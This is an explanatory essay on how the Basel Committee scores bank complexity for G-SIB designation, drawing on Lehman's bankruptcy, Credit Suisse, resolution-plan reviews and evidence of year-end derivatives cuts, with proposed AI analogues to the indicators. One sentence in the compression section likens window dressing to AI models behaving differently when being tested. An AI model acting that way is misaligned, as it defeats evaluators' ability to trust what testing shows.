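# Complexity indicators for banks and their possible counterparts for AI models

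## How a bank's complexity is scored

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is a bank whose failure would damage the world financial system, and which has to hold extra capital for that reason. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) publishes a list of these banks every November, based on scores from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that agrees common rules for international banks. Complexity makes up a fifth of each bank's score. The Committee calculates this part from three amounts: the face value of the bank's over-the-counter derivatives, the assets it values with inputs that can't be observed in a market, and the less liquid securities it holds to trade or sell.

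Banks report these three amounts as indicators of complexity, which nobody can measure directly. The amounts stand partly for opacity (how hard it is for outsiders to see what a bank contains or is doing) and partly for the difficulty of resolution, the supervisors' word for winding down a failing bank in an orderly way.

Both difficulties arise with advanced AI models too. Outsiders cannot easily see why a model behaves as it does, and it is not obvious how quickly a developer could contain or withdraw one that misbehaves. Possible counterparts to the three bank amounts are agentic autonomy (how much an AI system does toward a goal without human direction or approval), tool access (the software, accounts and systems that an AI agent can read from or act on) and the interpretability gap (the part of a model's behaviour that its developers and auditors cannot explain). It is far from clear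 that anyone can measure these well enough to base legal duties on them. Bank supervisors have already had to base duties on rough numbers, and they published their reasons, so their method is a useful place to start.

### Why the score measures impact

When large global banks failed or nearly failed in the crisis that began in 2007, supervisors had few ways to stop the trouble from spreading, and governments stepped in with public money on a massive scale. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2021), the chapter of the Basel rules now in force, sets out the economic argument for treating such banks differently. A bank that maximises its own profit ignores the damage its failure would do to everybody else. If its creditors expect a government rescue, they also have less reason to watch it, so it can take more risk at the taxpayer's expense.

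Designation is the official decision to put a bank in the class with extra duties. According to the FSB (2025), a designated bank must hold a higher capital buffer and enough loss-absorbing capital and debt to cover a failure. It must also prepare resolution plans, which senior regulators review, and meet stricter expectations for risk management.

The Committee decided that the score should measure the impact of a bank's failure on the global financial system and economy, "rather than the likelihood that a failure could occur". A cautious bank and a reckless one therefore get the same score if they report the same amounts. In 2011 many banks asked for indicators that reflected how risky their positions were, and the Committee refused for the same reason.

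That leaves a puzzle, since extra capital makes a failure less likely and does little about its impact. The two meet in a simple product:

expected impact = probability of failure × impact of failure

If the failure of a G-SIB would do four times the harm of the failure of the largest bank outside the group, its chance of failing has to be a quarter as large for the expected harm to match. *Global systemically important banks* (2011), the Basel Committee's cover note to the final rules of that November, estimates that matching the expected harm would take extra capital of roughly 1% to 8% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with the riskier ones counting for more). The Committee then chose requirements between 1% and 2.5%, plus a 3.5% requirement that would apply only if a bank outgrew all the others.

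The Basel Committee uses indicators rather than statistical models of each bank's contribution to systemic risk. In the July 2011 consultation paper that preceded the rules, *Global systemically important banks*, the Committee judged such models to be at a very early stage and worried that they would miss some of the ways in which a bank matters. The November cover note acknowledges that the indicators are proxies and calls them "a suite of approximate measures".

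### From thirteen amounts to one score

The score has five categories with equal weight, and thirteen indicators spread unevenly among them.

| Category (20% each) | Indicators, with their weight in the total score |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims outside the home country (10%); liabilities outside the home country (10%) |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system (6.67%); liabilities within the financial system (6.67%); securities outstanding (6.67%) |
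| Substitutability | Assets under custody (6.67%); payments (6.67%); underwriting (3.33%); trading volume (3.33%) |
| Complexity | Level 3 assets, notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives, and trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67% each) |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount, in euros, by the total for a sample of banks and multiplies by 10,000:

indicator score = 10,000 × (bank's amount ÷ sample total)

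The sample consists of the world's 75 largest banks, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. The Committee averages the indicator scores within each category, then averages the five category scores and rounds to a whole number of basis points (hundredths of a percentage point, called "points" from here on). Underwriting and trading volume together count for one third of their category, and the Committee caps the substitutability score at 500. A bank with 3% of the sample total on every indicator would score 300.

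Any bank that scores 130 points or more goes on the list. The Committee sorts listed banks into buckets 100 points wide, each with its own requirement for extra Common Equity Tier 1, the shareholders' capital that takes losses first. A score of 130 to 229 requires an extra 1.0% of risk-weighted assets, 230 to 329 requires 1.5%, 330 to 429 requires 2.0%, and 430 to 529 requires 2.5%. The bucket from 530 upwards requires 3.5%, and the Committee deliberately keeps it empty as a deterrent. If a bank ever landed there, the Committee would add a sixth bucket above it.

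The score is relative because its denominator is a sample total. In 2011 the Basel Committee planned to freeze the totals for three years at a time, so that a bank that shrank its activities could count on a lower score. *Global systemically important banks* (2013), a revision of the method, dropped this plan because the Committee could not remove the effect of exchange-rate movements and because updating the totals every third year would make scores jump. The totals now change annually, while the cut-off and the bucket boundaries are still based on data from the end of 2012. A bank can therefore get a lower score without shrinking if its rivals grow, and a bank that shrinks at the same rate as the others keeps the same score.

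Supervisors can override the calculated result, but the Basel Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases and with documented, verifiable evidence about impact. The Committee also says that views on the quality of a country's resolution framework "should not play a role" in deciding which banks are G-SIBs.

The Committee has a complexity category only because a more complex bank takes more time and money to resolve. A bank with a credible resolution plan, or one in a country with good laws for winding down banks, would therefore seem to deserve a lower score. GFMA, a trade body for large financial firms, pointed out in its response to the 2011 proposal that the score did not reflect how orderly a bank's resolution would be, and many others asked for a discount. The Committee replied in its cover note that resolution regimes were still being developed and that the failure of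 a G-SIB would do disproportionate damage even with better ones. It left national supervisors free to demand more capital from a bank without a credible plan, and said it might reconsider the matter after "tangible verifiable progress".

The Committee scores complexity but not resolvability, which the FSB's member authorities review separately for each bank. The best defence against the objection that this measures the wrong thing is probably practical. A judgement that one country's resolution law is better than another's would be hard to verify and easy to lobby over, whereas nobody needs to negotiate over a sum of derivatives. The Committee came close to a structural measure of resolvability in its July 2011 consultation paper, which listed the number of jurisdictions where a bank operates among its supplementary indicators. Supervisors could consult that number when exercising judgement,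 but it never entered the formula.

### What the three amounts contain

Banks follow the Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026), a 59-page manual that defines what goes into each amount. The official reasons for collecting these amounts mostly date from the July 2011 consultation, and the definitions do not always match those reasons.

Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate directly, away from an exchange, and whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. The notional amount is the face value used to calculate those payments. If two banks exchange a fixed 3% for a floating rate on EUR 100 million, and the floating rate averages 3.5% over a year, one pays the other EUR 0.5 million. Neither hands over the EUR 100 million, but that is the amount the indicator counts. The indicator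 covers every type of contract, and banks may not reduce the figure for collateral or for agreements to net what they owe each other. When a bank stands between a client and a clearing house as a party to both contracts, it reports both.

Many banks objected in 2011 that a net figure would be more sensible. The Committee replied that it wanted to measure relative complexity and had other rules to control risk. It reasoned that a bank becomes more complex the more derivatives it holds outside a central counterparty (a clearing house that steps between buyer and seller), especially when the bank has to be resolved, as in the failure of Lehman Brothers. The cover note confirms that the Committee intended to exclude centrally cleared contracts, but the end-2025 instructions require banks to report cleared and uncleared contracts under the same indicator. Moving a contract to a clearing house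 therefore no longer lowers a bank's score, although by the Committee's own reasoning it should make the bank simpler to wind down.

Level 3 assets are named for an accounting hierarchy that ranks valuations by how much of their input outsiders can observe. At the third level, the bank relies on its own estimate of the assumptions a market participant would make. An asset is classified by the lowest-level input that is significant to its valuation, so an asset with an observable price is still Level 3 if that price needs a large unobservable adjustment. The indicator is the gross fair value of all Level 3 assets on the balance sheet. It excludes assets that the bank carries at cost and reports at fair value only in a footnote.

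The Level 3 assets indicator is the closest of the three to a measure of opacity. In 2011 the Basel Committee argued that banks with a "high proportion" of Level 3 assets would face severe valuation problems in distress, and that the market would lose confidence in them. However, the formula compares a bank's Level 3 assets with those of other banks, not with the size of its own balance sheet. A very large bank with a small proportion of Level 3 assets can therefore score higher than a mid-sized bank that holds little else. That is defensible if the aim is to estimate the damage a bank's failure would do to the world, but the Committee's argument about confidence in a particular bank would favour giving the mid-sized bank the higher score.

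Trading and available-for-sale securities are bonds and shares that a bank holds to sell at a profit in the near term, or might sell when it needs to. The bank adds up their fair value without subtracting any short positions, and then removes the securities that count as high-quality liquid assets under a separate Basel rule on liquidity. The removal is only partial for the second tier of liquid assets. The bank deducts them after a reduction of 15%, 25% or 50%, depending on type, so that EUR 100 of the safest second-tier bonds still leaves EUR 15 in the indicator. (That rule also calls its tiers Level 1 and Level 2, which have nothing to do with Level 3 assets.)

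The stated worry here is a fire sale, in which a bank under stress sells its securities quickly, prices fall, and other institutions have to write down their own holdings of the same securities. The Committee took out the liquid assets in 2013 because selling them quickly is less likely to depress prices, and because some respondents had complained that banks should not be penalized for holding assets the liquidity rule requires. The fire-sale argument is a reasonable one about contagion, but it has little to do with complexity. Of the three official reasons, only the one for derivatives mentions resolution.

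### A worked score

The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals each year on its web page *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* (2025), which also gives the bucket boundaries. The totals for the end of 2024 can be used to score a hypothetical bank with EUR 50,000 billion of notional derivatives, EUR 20 billion of Level 3 assets and EUR 150 billion of securities.

| Indicator | Bank (EUR bn) | Sample total, end-2024 (EUR bn) | Indicator score | Points in the total score |
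|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notional amount of OTC derivatives | 50,000 | 715,872 | 698 | 46.6 |
| Level 3 assets | 20 | 756 | 265 | 17.6 |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | 150 | 4,445 | 337 | 22.5 |

The three indicator scores average 433, and a fifth of that is about 87. Complexity alone would not put this bank on the list, but it supplies two thirds of the 130 points needed, which is also most of the width of a bucket. The score is relative to the totals for all the banks measured. Against the totals for the end of 2023, the same three amounts would have earned about 94 points, so a bank that changed nothing in 2024 would have lost nearly 8 points because other banks expanded.

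Because the three shares have equal weights, EUR 1 billion of Level 3 assets adds as much to the score as about EUR 947 billion of notional derivatives or EUR 5.9 billion of securities. It also adds as much as about EUR 50 billion of total exposures, the measure of size. Nobody at the Committee seems to have argued for these ratios. They depend on the sample totals, so they change over time. At the end of 2017, when the sample's Level 3 assets came to only EUR 387 billion, EUR 1 billion of them added as much as about EUR 1,299 billion of notional derivatives.

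A bank that wants to lower its score by 10 points can sell about EUR 11 billion of Level 3 assets, sell about EUR 67 billion of securities, or cut the notional amount of its derivatives by EUR 10,700 billion. For the invented bank, the first option means selling more than half of its Level 3 assets, and the last means cutting its derivatives book by about a fifth. But a derivatives book usually contains many contracts that offset one another, and a bank can cancel these in pairs without selling anything and with little change to its risk. Banks are therefore likely to try this first, and their filings do show notional amounts dropping around the year-end.

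### The lists of 2025 and 2026

Complexity nominally counts for a fifth of a bank's score, but lately it has accounted for a larger share of the changes in scores. The 2025 list, based on end-2024 data, contained the same 29 banks as the year before, with some in different buckets. The FSB attributed the moves largely to changes in the banks' activities, with complexity "the largest contributor to score movements".

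The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published the next list on 25 November 2026. Gandel (2026), in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, reported for Reuters that the 29 names were again the same, but two banks had moved to different buffer levels. BNP Paribas rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, and the Japanese group MUFG fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. JPMorgan Chase remained alone at 2.5%. For American banks, the Federal Reserve sets the actual buffer, using a second scoring method alongside the Basel one. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) in Hungary and 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) in China both relay the FSB's explanation that complexity again had the strongest effect on scores.

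The FSB was describing changes in scores, and a category can be the main source of the changes while contributing no more than the others to the scores themselves. The FSB also did not say in 2025 which of the three indicators had moved. The sample totals weakly suggest it was securities, which grew by about 15% during 2024, against 8% for notional derivatives and 4% for Level 3 assets. The evidence is weak because growth in a total shifts individual scores only where some banks grow faster than others.

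A bank that crosses a boundary may have to hold billions of euros more in capital. BNP Paribas, for example, has to add half a percentage point by 1 January 2028, which comes to EUR 4 billion for every EUR 800 billion of risk-weighted assets.

### Four tests of a credible measure

With that much money at stake, a bank has a strong incentive to find the cheapest way to change its numbers. An AI developer would have the same incentive if a number determined which of its models carried extra duties. To withstand this pressure, a measure must have a fixed unit, outsiders must be able to repeat and check it, it must be hard to change without changing the underlying bank or model, and it must track what it stands for. The bank indicators meet these four tests to different degrees.

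Every amount is in euros, converted at exchange rates that the Committee publishes and forbids banks to round. The dates are less uniform, because each bank reports as of its own financial year-end. For the 2025 list, according to the FSB, most banks used 31 December 2024, but the Canadian banks used 31 October and the Indian and Japanese banks 31 March 2025. Much of the manual is meant to ensure that two banks with the same contracts report the same figure. Figures for Level 3 assets are less consistent, because the bank's accountants have to decide whether an unobservable adjustment is "significant", and two honest teams could disagree.

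Outsiders can recalculate the score of any bank with total exposures above EUR 200 billion, because these banks must publish all thirteen indicators and the Basel Committee publishes the totals and thresholds. The Committee aimed for this from the beginning, after banks complained that the method was not transparent. However, outsiders cannot revalue a bank's Level 3 assets or count its contracts, so they have to trust auditors and supervisors for those figures. Correcting a mistake in one bank's figures also changes the totals, and therefore every other bank's score.

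The weakest point of the design seems to be that banks can manipulate their scores. The complexity amounts are measured only on the reporting date, so a bank can lower its score by reducing them for that date and letting them grow back afterwards. Supervisors call this window dressing. An average over the year would be harder to manipulate but would require more reporting.

The hardest of the four questions to settle is whether the indicators measure what they stand for. The Committee's evidence in 2011 was thin. It said that the indicators together produced a ranking "consistent with experience and sound judgement", which in effect means that the ranking matched what the people judging it already expected. Stronger evidence would have to come from banks that failed. If the indicators work, large derivatives books, hard-to-value assets and big holdings of securities should have made those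 failures slower, costlier or more contagious.

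## What bank failures show about derivatives, hard-to-value assets and trading books

Evidence from failed banks is scarce because governments usually rescue large banks before they have to be wound down. The main exception is Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Basel Committee had Lehman in mind when it decided to count derivatives, so Lehman should be an easy test for the indicators.

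Fleming and Sarkar, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, followed the case through the court filings in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014). They concluded that much of the complexity of the bankruptcy lay in settling the over-the-counter derivatives. The Committee therefore seems to have been right to count these derivatives, though it is less clear that it chose the right way to count them.

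### Lehman's derivatives

Lehman's derivatives had a notional amount of about $35 trillion, roughly 5% of the world total. They consisted of more than 900,000 trades under a little over 6,000 contracts. Each contract was a master agreement that set the terms for every trade between Lehman and one counterparty, so it could cover thousands of trades. The exact numbers are still unclear, and the managers of the bankrupt estate gave at least three totals for the trades, from 906,000 to 1,178,000.

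On the Sunday before Lehman's holding company filed for bankruptcy, the big dealers held a special trading session to cancel positions that offset one another, but they traded very little. The holding company had guaranteed almost all of the group's derivatives, so its filing the next day put Lehman in default on nearly all of them at once. American bankruptcy law normally stops creditors from collecting their money, but it makes an exception for derivatives, and most counterparties used that exception to end their contracts and seize any collateral they held. By 13 November, 733,000 trades had ended.

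Ending the trades was the quick part. For each contract, the estate then had to agree with the counterparty on which trades existed, value every one of them, and negotiate a single payment. Fleming and Sarkar collected the estate's progress reports:

| Date | Contracts reconciled | Contracts valued | Contracts finally settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | 45% | 35% | 6% |
| November 2009 | 61% | 50% | 17% |
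| September 2010 | 95% | 87% | 46% |
| March 2011 | 99% | 99% | 59% |
| December 2012 | – | – | 84% |

Two years after the filing, the estate had valued 87% of the contracts but settled fewer than half. About 1,000 were still open at the start of 2013.

Counterparties that owed Lehman money had no reason to settle quickly. Most chose not to end their contracts and stopped making payments on the grounds that Lehman was in default. The estate had to ask the court for special procedures, including mediation, to get these contracts sold or closed. Contracts with the largest banks took the longest to resolve. In January 2011, 148 contracts with the thirty largest counterparties covered 817,221 of the 891,752 trades outstanding. Those thirty counterparties belonged to thirteen financial groups.

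Lehman also had 66,000 interest rate swap trades at the clearing house LCH.Clearnet, with a notional amount of $9 trillion, equal to about a quarter of the $35 trillion. The clearing house closed them all out within three weeks, and the collateral it held covered the cost, so nobody else in the market lost money on them. The contracts outside clearing houses took more than four years.

So the notional amount was a poor guide to how long the wind-down would take. Whether the contracts were cleared mattered far more, because a clearing house had a single set of prices and already held collateral. That supports the Committee's original plan to leave cleared contracts out of the indicator. Under the current rules, a dollar of notional that took three weeks to close out would add as much to a bank's score as a dollar that took four years.

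### Values that nobody could agree on

The standard contract allowed the surviving party to claim what it would cost to replace each trade, usually based on quotes from at least three dealers. In September 2008 dealers' buying and selling prices were far apart and three quotes were probably hard to get, so counterparties had a lot of room to choose a favourable number. The Japanese bank Nomura appeared to owe Lehman $484 million shortly before their trades ended. It then switched to a different valuation method and claimed that Lehman owed it $217 million.

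The estate accused the big banks of inflating their claims. The thirty largest counterparties claimed $21.8 billion, and the estate's 2011 plan allowed them $10.3 billion. To avoid fighting each case in court, the estate proposed valuing contracts at the midpoint between buying and selling prices at the close of a fixed date, plus a charge for the contract's maturity and risk. When the court confirmed the plan in December 2011, only eight of the thirteen groups had settled.

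These disputes fit the reasoning behind the Level 3 indicator, that a bank is harder to wind down if its valuations rest on judgement. But many of the disputed trades were probably ordinary swaps, which a bank could have valued from market prices a few months earlier. They would not have counted as Level 3 assets at the last reporting date before the crisis. An indicator measured at a calm year-end will therefore tend to understate how much becomes hard to value in a crisis.

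The rest of Lehman's balance sheet was hard to value too. On the day of the filing, the price of Lehman's senior bonds implied that creditors would recover about 30% of their money. A month later it implied 9%, and in 2011 the estate estimated 16% for creditors of the holding company. According to *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, outside creditors of the whole group had received about 31% by early 2019. Recoveries improved mainly because the prices of Lehman's assets, especially loans, real estate and private equity, rose with the economy.

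Banks often have to value these kinds of assets without market prices, so the Committee was right to worry about them. But the price of an easily valued asset can also fall and recover, and the recovery figures can't separate that from real uncertainty about what the asset was worth. The delay also reduced the value of the payments. When the economists discounted them back to September 2008, the 31% fell to between 21% and 26%.

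Lehman's losses are harder to interpret because it prepared poorly for bankruptcy. It engaged bankruptcy lawyers only on 10 September, partly because its managers feared that planning for failure would cause it. The bankruptcy examiner, Anton Valukas, estimated that the abrupt filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value. Part of this was derivatives receivables that a slower wind-down could have saved, although Fleming and Sarkar mention a competing view that the estate lost little on its derivatives, because the court later threw out some of the overstated claims. If the $75 billion is roughly right, much of the damage came from having no plan, and a plan would not have changed the amounts Lehman reported for derivatives, hard-to-value assets and its trading book.

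### The securities

Lehman's US broker-dealer, the subsidiary that traded securities for itself and its customers, came close to the kind of fire sale whose risk the securities indicator is meant to measure. Its borrowing in one of its main funding markets, where lenders take securities as collateral, fell from $80 billion at the end of May 2008 to $650 million on 19 September.

The Federal Reserve filled part of the gap by lending the broker-dealer between $20 billion and $28 billion a day from 15 to 17 September. On the first day, about four fifths of the collateral was neither Treasury nor agency securities, and corporate bonds alone made up 42%. Barclays then took over the lending and, after a dispute about which securities it had agreed to take, completed its purchase of most of the business on 22 September. The broker-dealer's customers eventually got back all of their almost $190 billion.

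The case therefore doesn't show how far prices would have fallen if the broker-dealer had been forced to sell. It suggests that a large stock of less liquid securities creates a need for a lender of last resort, and Fleming and Sarkar note that Congress has since restricted the Fed's power to act as one. The liquid part of the book caused much less trouble. By the end of October, a clearing house had netted and liquidated $190 billion of government bond positions and $329 billion of forward trades in mortgage securities without large losses. This fits the Committee's decision in 2013 to remove the most liquid securities from the indicator.

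One of the clearest trading losses came from exchange-traded derivatives, which none of the three indicators count. Lehman held them at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, mostly to hedge its over-the-counter swaps. When the holding company's default ended the swaps, the exchange-traded derivatives became large unhedged positions. The exchange transferred them to three firms within days, and Lehman's broker-dealer lost more than $1.2 billion on the transfer.

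### Legal entities and borders

Lehman had 209 registered subsidiaries in 21 countries. Four bodies of American law applied to its companies in the United States, and the insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions applied to the rest. Outside the United States, Lehman dealt in derivatives through its British broker-dealer. That company entered insolvency proceedings under British law on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy, and it demanded more than $8 billion from its American sister company.

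In many cases neither Lehman nor its clients were sure which Lehman company owed the money. Some subsidiaries had acted as agents for others in the same transaction, and the companies filed for bankruptcy on different dates in different countries. Fleming and Sarkar list this organisational complexity among the reasons for the delays, along with the number of claims and the lack of planning.

It also affected how much creditors recovered. Most of Lehman's derivatives subsidiaries had positive net worth when they filed, and their creditors were paid in full. Creditors of the holding company argued that they deserved a share of the subsidiaries' assets because the holding company had guaranteed the subsidiaries' debts. After long negotiations, the bankruptcy plan redirected 20% to 30% of the payments due to several subsidiaries' creditors to the holding company's creditors. Partly for this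 reason, creditors of the largest derivatives subsidiary had received only 40% of their claims by 2019.

The complexity score captures none of this. A bank reports its amounts for the whole group, so the totals would be the same whether it booked its trades in two companies or fifty. The cross-jurisdictional category of the G-SIB score does not measure how many legal systems would be involved either.

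Counting a bank's subsidiaries is easy and leaves little room for judgement, but Lehman's failure suggests that the count would also be a rough measure of complexity. Lehman had registered subsidiaries in 21 countries, and most of the jurisdictions that became involved when it failed were not among them. The count would also have missed the holding company's guarantees, which did more to spread the default than the number of companies did. And a bank could lower its count by merging dormant companies, without changing any of its trades.

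### Credit Suisse

Lehman failed before there was a list of G-SIBs. According to the Swiss Expert Group on Banking Stability, Credit Suisse was the first bank on the list to face imminent resolution, on 19 March 2023. The Swiss state instead backed a takeover by UBS, so nobody had to close out Credit Suisse's derivatives or sell its securities under a resolution procedure.

FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, traced the collapse of Credit Suisse to the bank's failure to carry out its strategy, repeated scandals and management errors. Clients, investors and markets lost confidence, and clients withdrew so much money that the bank was at risk of immediate insolvency. This explanation has little to do with the three indicators, but the Committee did not choose them to predict failures. It did justify the Level 3 indicator partly by the market's loss of confidence, but by FINMA's account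 Credit Suisse lost that confidence for other reasons.

FINMA had also graded Credit Suisse's plans for its own failure, and gave them full marks just months before the rescue, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). Nobody carried out the plan, so it may have been a good one. finews.asia's *FSB: Other Options Existed for Credit Suisse Takeover* reported that the FSB's review of the 2023 failures found the authorities could have resolved the bank within the existing international framework. We can only guess whether a resolution would have been slow or expensive, and whether derivatives would have been the reason.

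One disorderly bankruptcy and one rescue are too few to estimate how much an extra EUR 1 trillion of notional derivatives or EUR 1 billion of Level 3 assets adds to the cost of a wind-down. Most of the other large banks that got into trouble in 2008 were also rescued, so we can't observe the wind-down costs that the indicators are supposed to represent.

### Rehearsing a failure

As a partial substitute, American regulators make healthy banks practise for failure. The largest banks must file resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how they could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans together and test some of the abilities the banks claim to have.

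In June 2024 the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced that they had found a weakness in the resolution plans of four of the eight largest banks (*Agencies announce results of resolution plan review*, 2024). The banks were Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and all four weaknesses concerned derivatives.

According to their letters to the banks, the agencies changed the assumptions in each bank's own plan and asked it to simulate unwinding its derivatives and trading positions, first quickly (the "fast run") and then again after its staff had time to check the figures (the "slow run"). The simulation helps estimate how much capital and cash the bank would need to get through resolution. In the letter to Citigroup, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) wrote that the bank's systems could not take in updated scenarios and that unreliable data had contributed to "materially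 inaccurate" estimates.

Goldman Sachs had a different fault. In their letter to the bank, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2024) objected that it did not sort its trades finely enough to estimate how long it would take to exit each part of the portfolio and what that would cost. The bank had assumed that other dealers would take over all the positions at the end of the resolution period. The notional indicator has much the same flaw, since it adds up plain swaps and one-off contracts as if they were equally easy to exit.

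Bloomberg (2024) reported findings on the other two banks that JPMorgan could not update some economic conditions when it calculated the capital and liquidity it would need, and that Bank of America's plan would not work for some derivatives transactions. JPMorgan Chase (2025) says its shortcoming was in forecasting, including how it modelled the unwinding of its derivatives.

These findings all concerned whether the bank could quickly work out what an unwinding would require. A bank with a huge derivatives book and excellent records might pass the test when a smaller bank with bad records fails it. Lehman's estate, which had several totals for the number of trades, would presumably have failed. The test is therefore probably a better guide to resolvability than the notional amount of a bank's derivatives. An AI developer could face a similar drill that measured how quickly it can contain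 or withdraw a system.

But unlike the Basel Committee's sums, a test of this kind needs somebody to judge the result, and the judges can disagree. The FDIC called Citigroup's weakness a "deficiency", which could undermine the feasibility of the plan, while the Federal Reserve called it a "shortcoming", which only raises questions about feasibility. Under the agencies' rules, the milder finding prevailed. The FDIC's own board was split. In *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill*, Hill (2024) explained that he had voted against the harsher finding because the bank's data problems were old, already subject to enforcement actions, and being fixed. Both sides agreed on what the test had found.

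On 22 May 2026 the Federal Reserve and FDIC announced that they had found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans of the eight American banks or of 56 foreign ones, and that the four derivatives weaknesses had been satisfactorily addressed (*Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). Banking Dive quoted some of the improvements from the letters. For example, JPMorgan can now adjust the economic and market assumptions in its simulation, and Bank of America can run its wind-down tool for dates outside its normal production process.

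The evidence that the banks fixed the problems is weaker than the evidence that the problems existed. In their new letter to Citigroup, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2026) said they reached their decision on derivatives by reviewing the bank's plan and reports from its own risk managers and internal auditors. The same review included a new exercise, but it covered how Citigroup would cope with a shortage of capital and cash. A 2021 shortcoming concerning the quality of the bank's data is still open.

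Derivatives and trading is only one of the six vulnerabilities on which the agencies want plans to focus, according to Citigroup (2025). The others are capital, liquidity, governance, operations, and legal entities and how easily the bank could separate them. The complexity indicators bear most directly on derivatives and trading. In the 2024 letters, the agencies also told banks to list the approvals they would need from foreign authorities. Lehman's administrators ran into problems with such approvals, which can't be measured by adding up a bank's assets.

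Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and head of another American bank regulator, sees limited value in the whole exercise and abstained when the FDIC voted on the 2026 letters. Gould (2026) argued that the failure of a G-SIB will "almost certainly not" go according to its plan, and that further testing would add cost without much benefit. He is probably right about the first point, given how quickly events moved at both Lehman and Credit Suisse, but it doesn't follow that further testing would bring little benefit. Lehman's managers had barely begun to plan when they filed for bankruptcy, and even a plan that went wrong in places would have shown the estate which companies held which trades.

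## What bank filings show about the three indicators

Healthy banks provide far more evidence than failed ones. Large American banks send the Federal Reserve a Systemic Risk Report every quarter with the amounts behind their G-SIB scores, but for most of these amounts only the December figure affects how much extra capital a bank must hold. If a bank trims an amount just to lower its score, the amount should dip in December and recover in the new year. The reports can show which of the three indicators a bank can easily change, but not whether the indicators measure complexity.

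### The December drop in derivatives

In *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) looked for this dip at the eight American G-SIBs. Their control group was 20 other large banks that file the same report but have no surcharge to reduce. They tested 13 indicators: the 12 in the American version of the Basel score and a measure of short-term borrowing that the Federal Reserve adds.

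Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups change over the year. If the G-SIBs' derivatives fell by 10% between the first and fourth quarters while the other banks' stayed flat, the estimated effect would be a 10% drop. The economists also allowed for lasting differences between banks, events that affected every bank in the same quarter, and different trends in the two groups.

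In the fourth quarter, G-SIBs cut the notional amount of their over-the-counter derivatives by 13.4% relative to the other banks, the only statistically significant fall among the 13 amounts. Neither Level 3 assets nor trading and available-for-sale securities changed significantly.

The estimate comes from eight G-SIBs and only three Decembers, because banks began filing the report quarterly in 2016 and the data stop in September 2019. With so few observations, a real cut of 2% or 3% in securities could easily go unnoticed. The surcharge also took effect at the start of 2016, so these data can't rule out that big derivatives dealers were already shrinking their books every December before then.

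To check this, the economists used another filing, which covers interest rate derivatives, by far the largest type, and goes back to 1996. The longer history let them subtract any December pattern that the G-SIBs already had before the surcharge. After the surcharge was introduced, G-SIBs cut interest rate swaps by a further 10.4% in the fourth quarter and forwards by 24.3%, while options hardly changed. This is better evidence that the surcharge caused the drop, but it covers only three Decembers after the change. Berry and colleagues also cite research that found similar year-end adjustments at European banks.

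A 13.4% drop in notional amount would take about 6 points off the score of the hypothetical bank with EUR 50,000 billion of derivatives, whose notional amount contributes 46.6 points. This would not change the bank's capital requirement if its score were in the middle of a bucket. If scores were spread evenly over a bucket 100 points wide, about one bank in sixteen would be close enough to the lower boundary to move down a bucket. A bank that did so with EUR 500 billion of risk-weighted assets would need EUR 2.5 billion less capital.

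Selling Level 3 assets or securities to get the same 6 points would shrink the bank's business, which is presumably why banks cut derivatives instead.

### Compression, netting and client clearing

Banks reduce notional amounts mostly through compression, which means cancelling contracts that offset one another and replacing them with a smaller contract that carries the same market risk. Suppose Bank A pays a fixed interest rate to Bank B on EUR 100 million, B pays the same rate to Bank C on EUR 100 million, and C pays it to A on EUR 80 million. All three contracts end on the same date. A pays on 100 and receives on 80, so in effect it pays on 20, while B's two contracts cancel out.

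The three banks can replace all three contracts with one in which A pays C on EUR 20 million. No bank's exposure to interest rates changes, but A's notional amount falls from EUR 180 million to EUR 20 million, and B's from EUR 200 million to zero.

Compression is good in itself, because if B failed after the exercise, its administrators would have no swaps to value. If banks compressed their books steadily through the year, a lower indicator would reflect books that had become simpler. The December pattern is harder to defend, because the bank gets credit all year for a book it keeps small only around the reporting date. People who test AI systems have a similar worry about models that behave differently when they are being tested.

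The notional amount also ignores netting, as banks complained in 2011. Two banks might have a thousand swaps with each other, some together worth EUR 300 million to one bank and the rest together worth EUR 290 million to the other. If either bank fails, their master agreement reduces these to a single payment of EUR 10 million. The notional amount counts every contract in full, so it greatly overstates what either bank could lose.

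But the indicator is supposed to measure the work of winding a bank down, and Lehman's estate found that netting reduces the loss by much more than it reduces the work. So there is a case for using the gross figure. It is harder to justify counting a contract that expires next week as much as one that runs for thirty years, since administrators could wait for the first to end. Equal counting may also partly explain why forwards fell by more than swaps, because many forwards are short and a bank can let them expire in December and write new ones in January.

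In client clearing, a bank stands between a client and a clearing house and has to report both contracts. A client's EUR 100 million swap therefore adds EUR 200 million to the bank's notional amount, even though the two contracts cancel out and leave the bank with no market risk.

The case for excluding these contracts is that regulators want trades to go through clearing houses, and charging the banks that provide access makes clearing more expensive. Lehman's cleared swaps were also the part of its derivatives business that closed most quickly. The cost seems to matter in practice. JP Morgan urged its clients to compress their trades because of G-SIB fears, according to the headline of a 2017 Risk.net article that Berry and colleagues cite.

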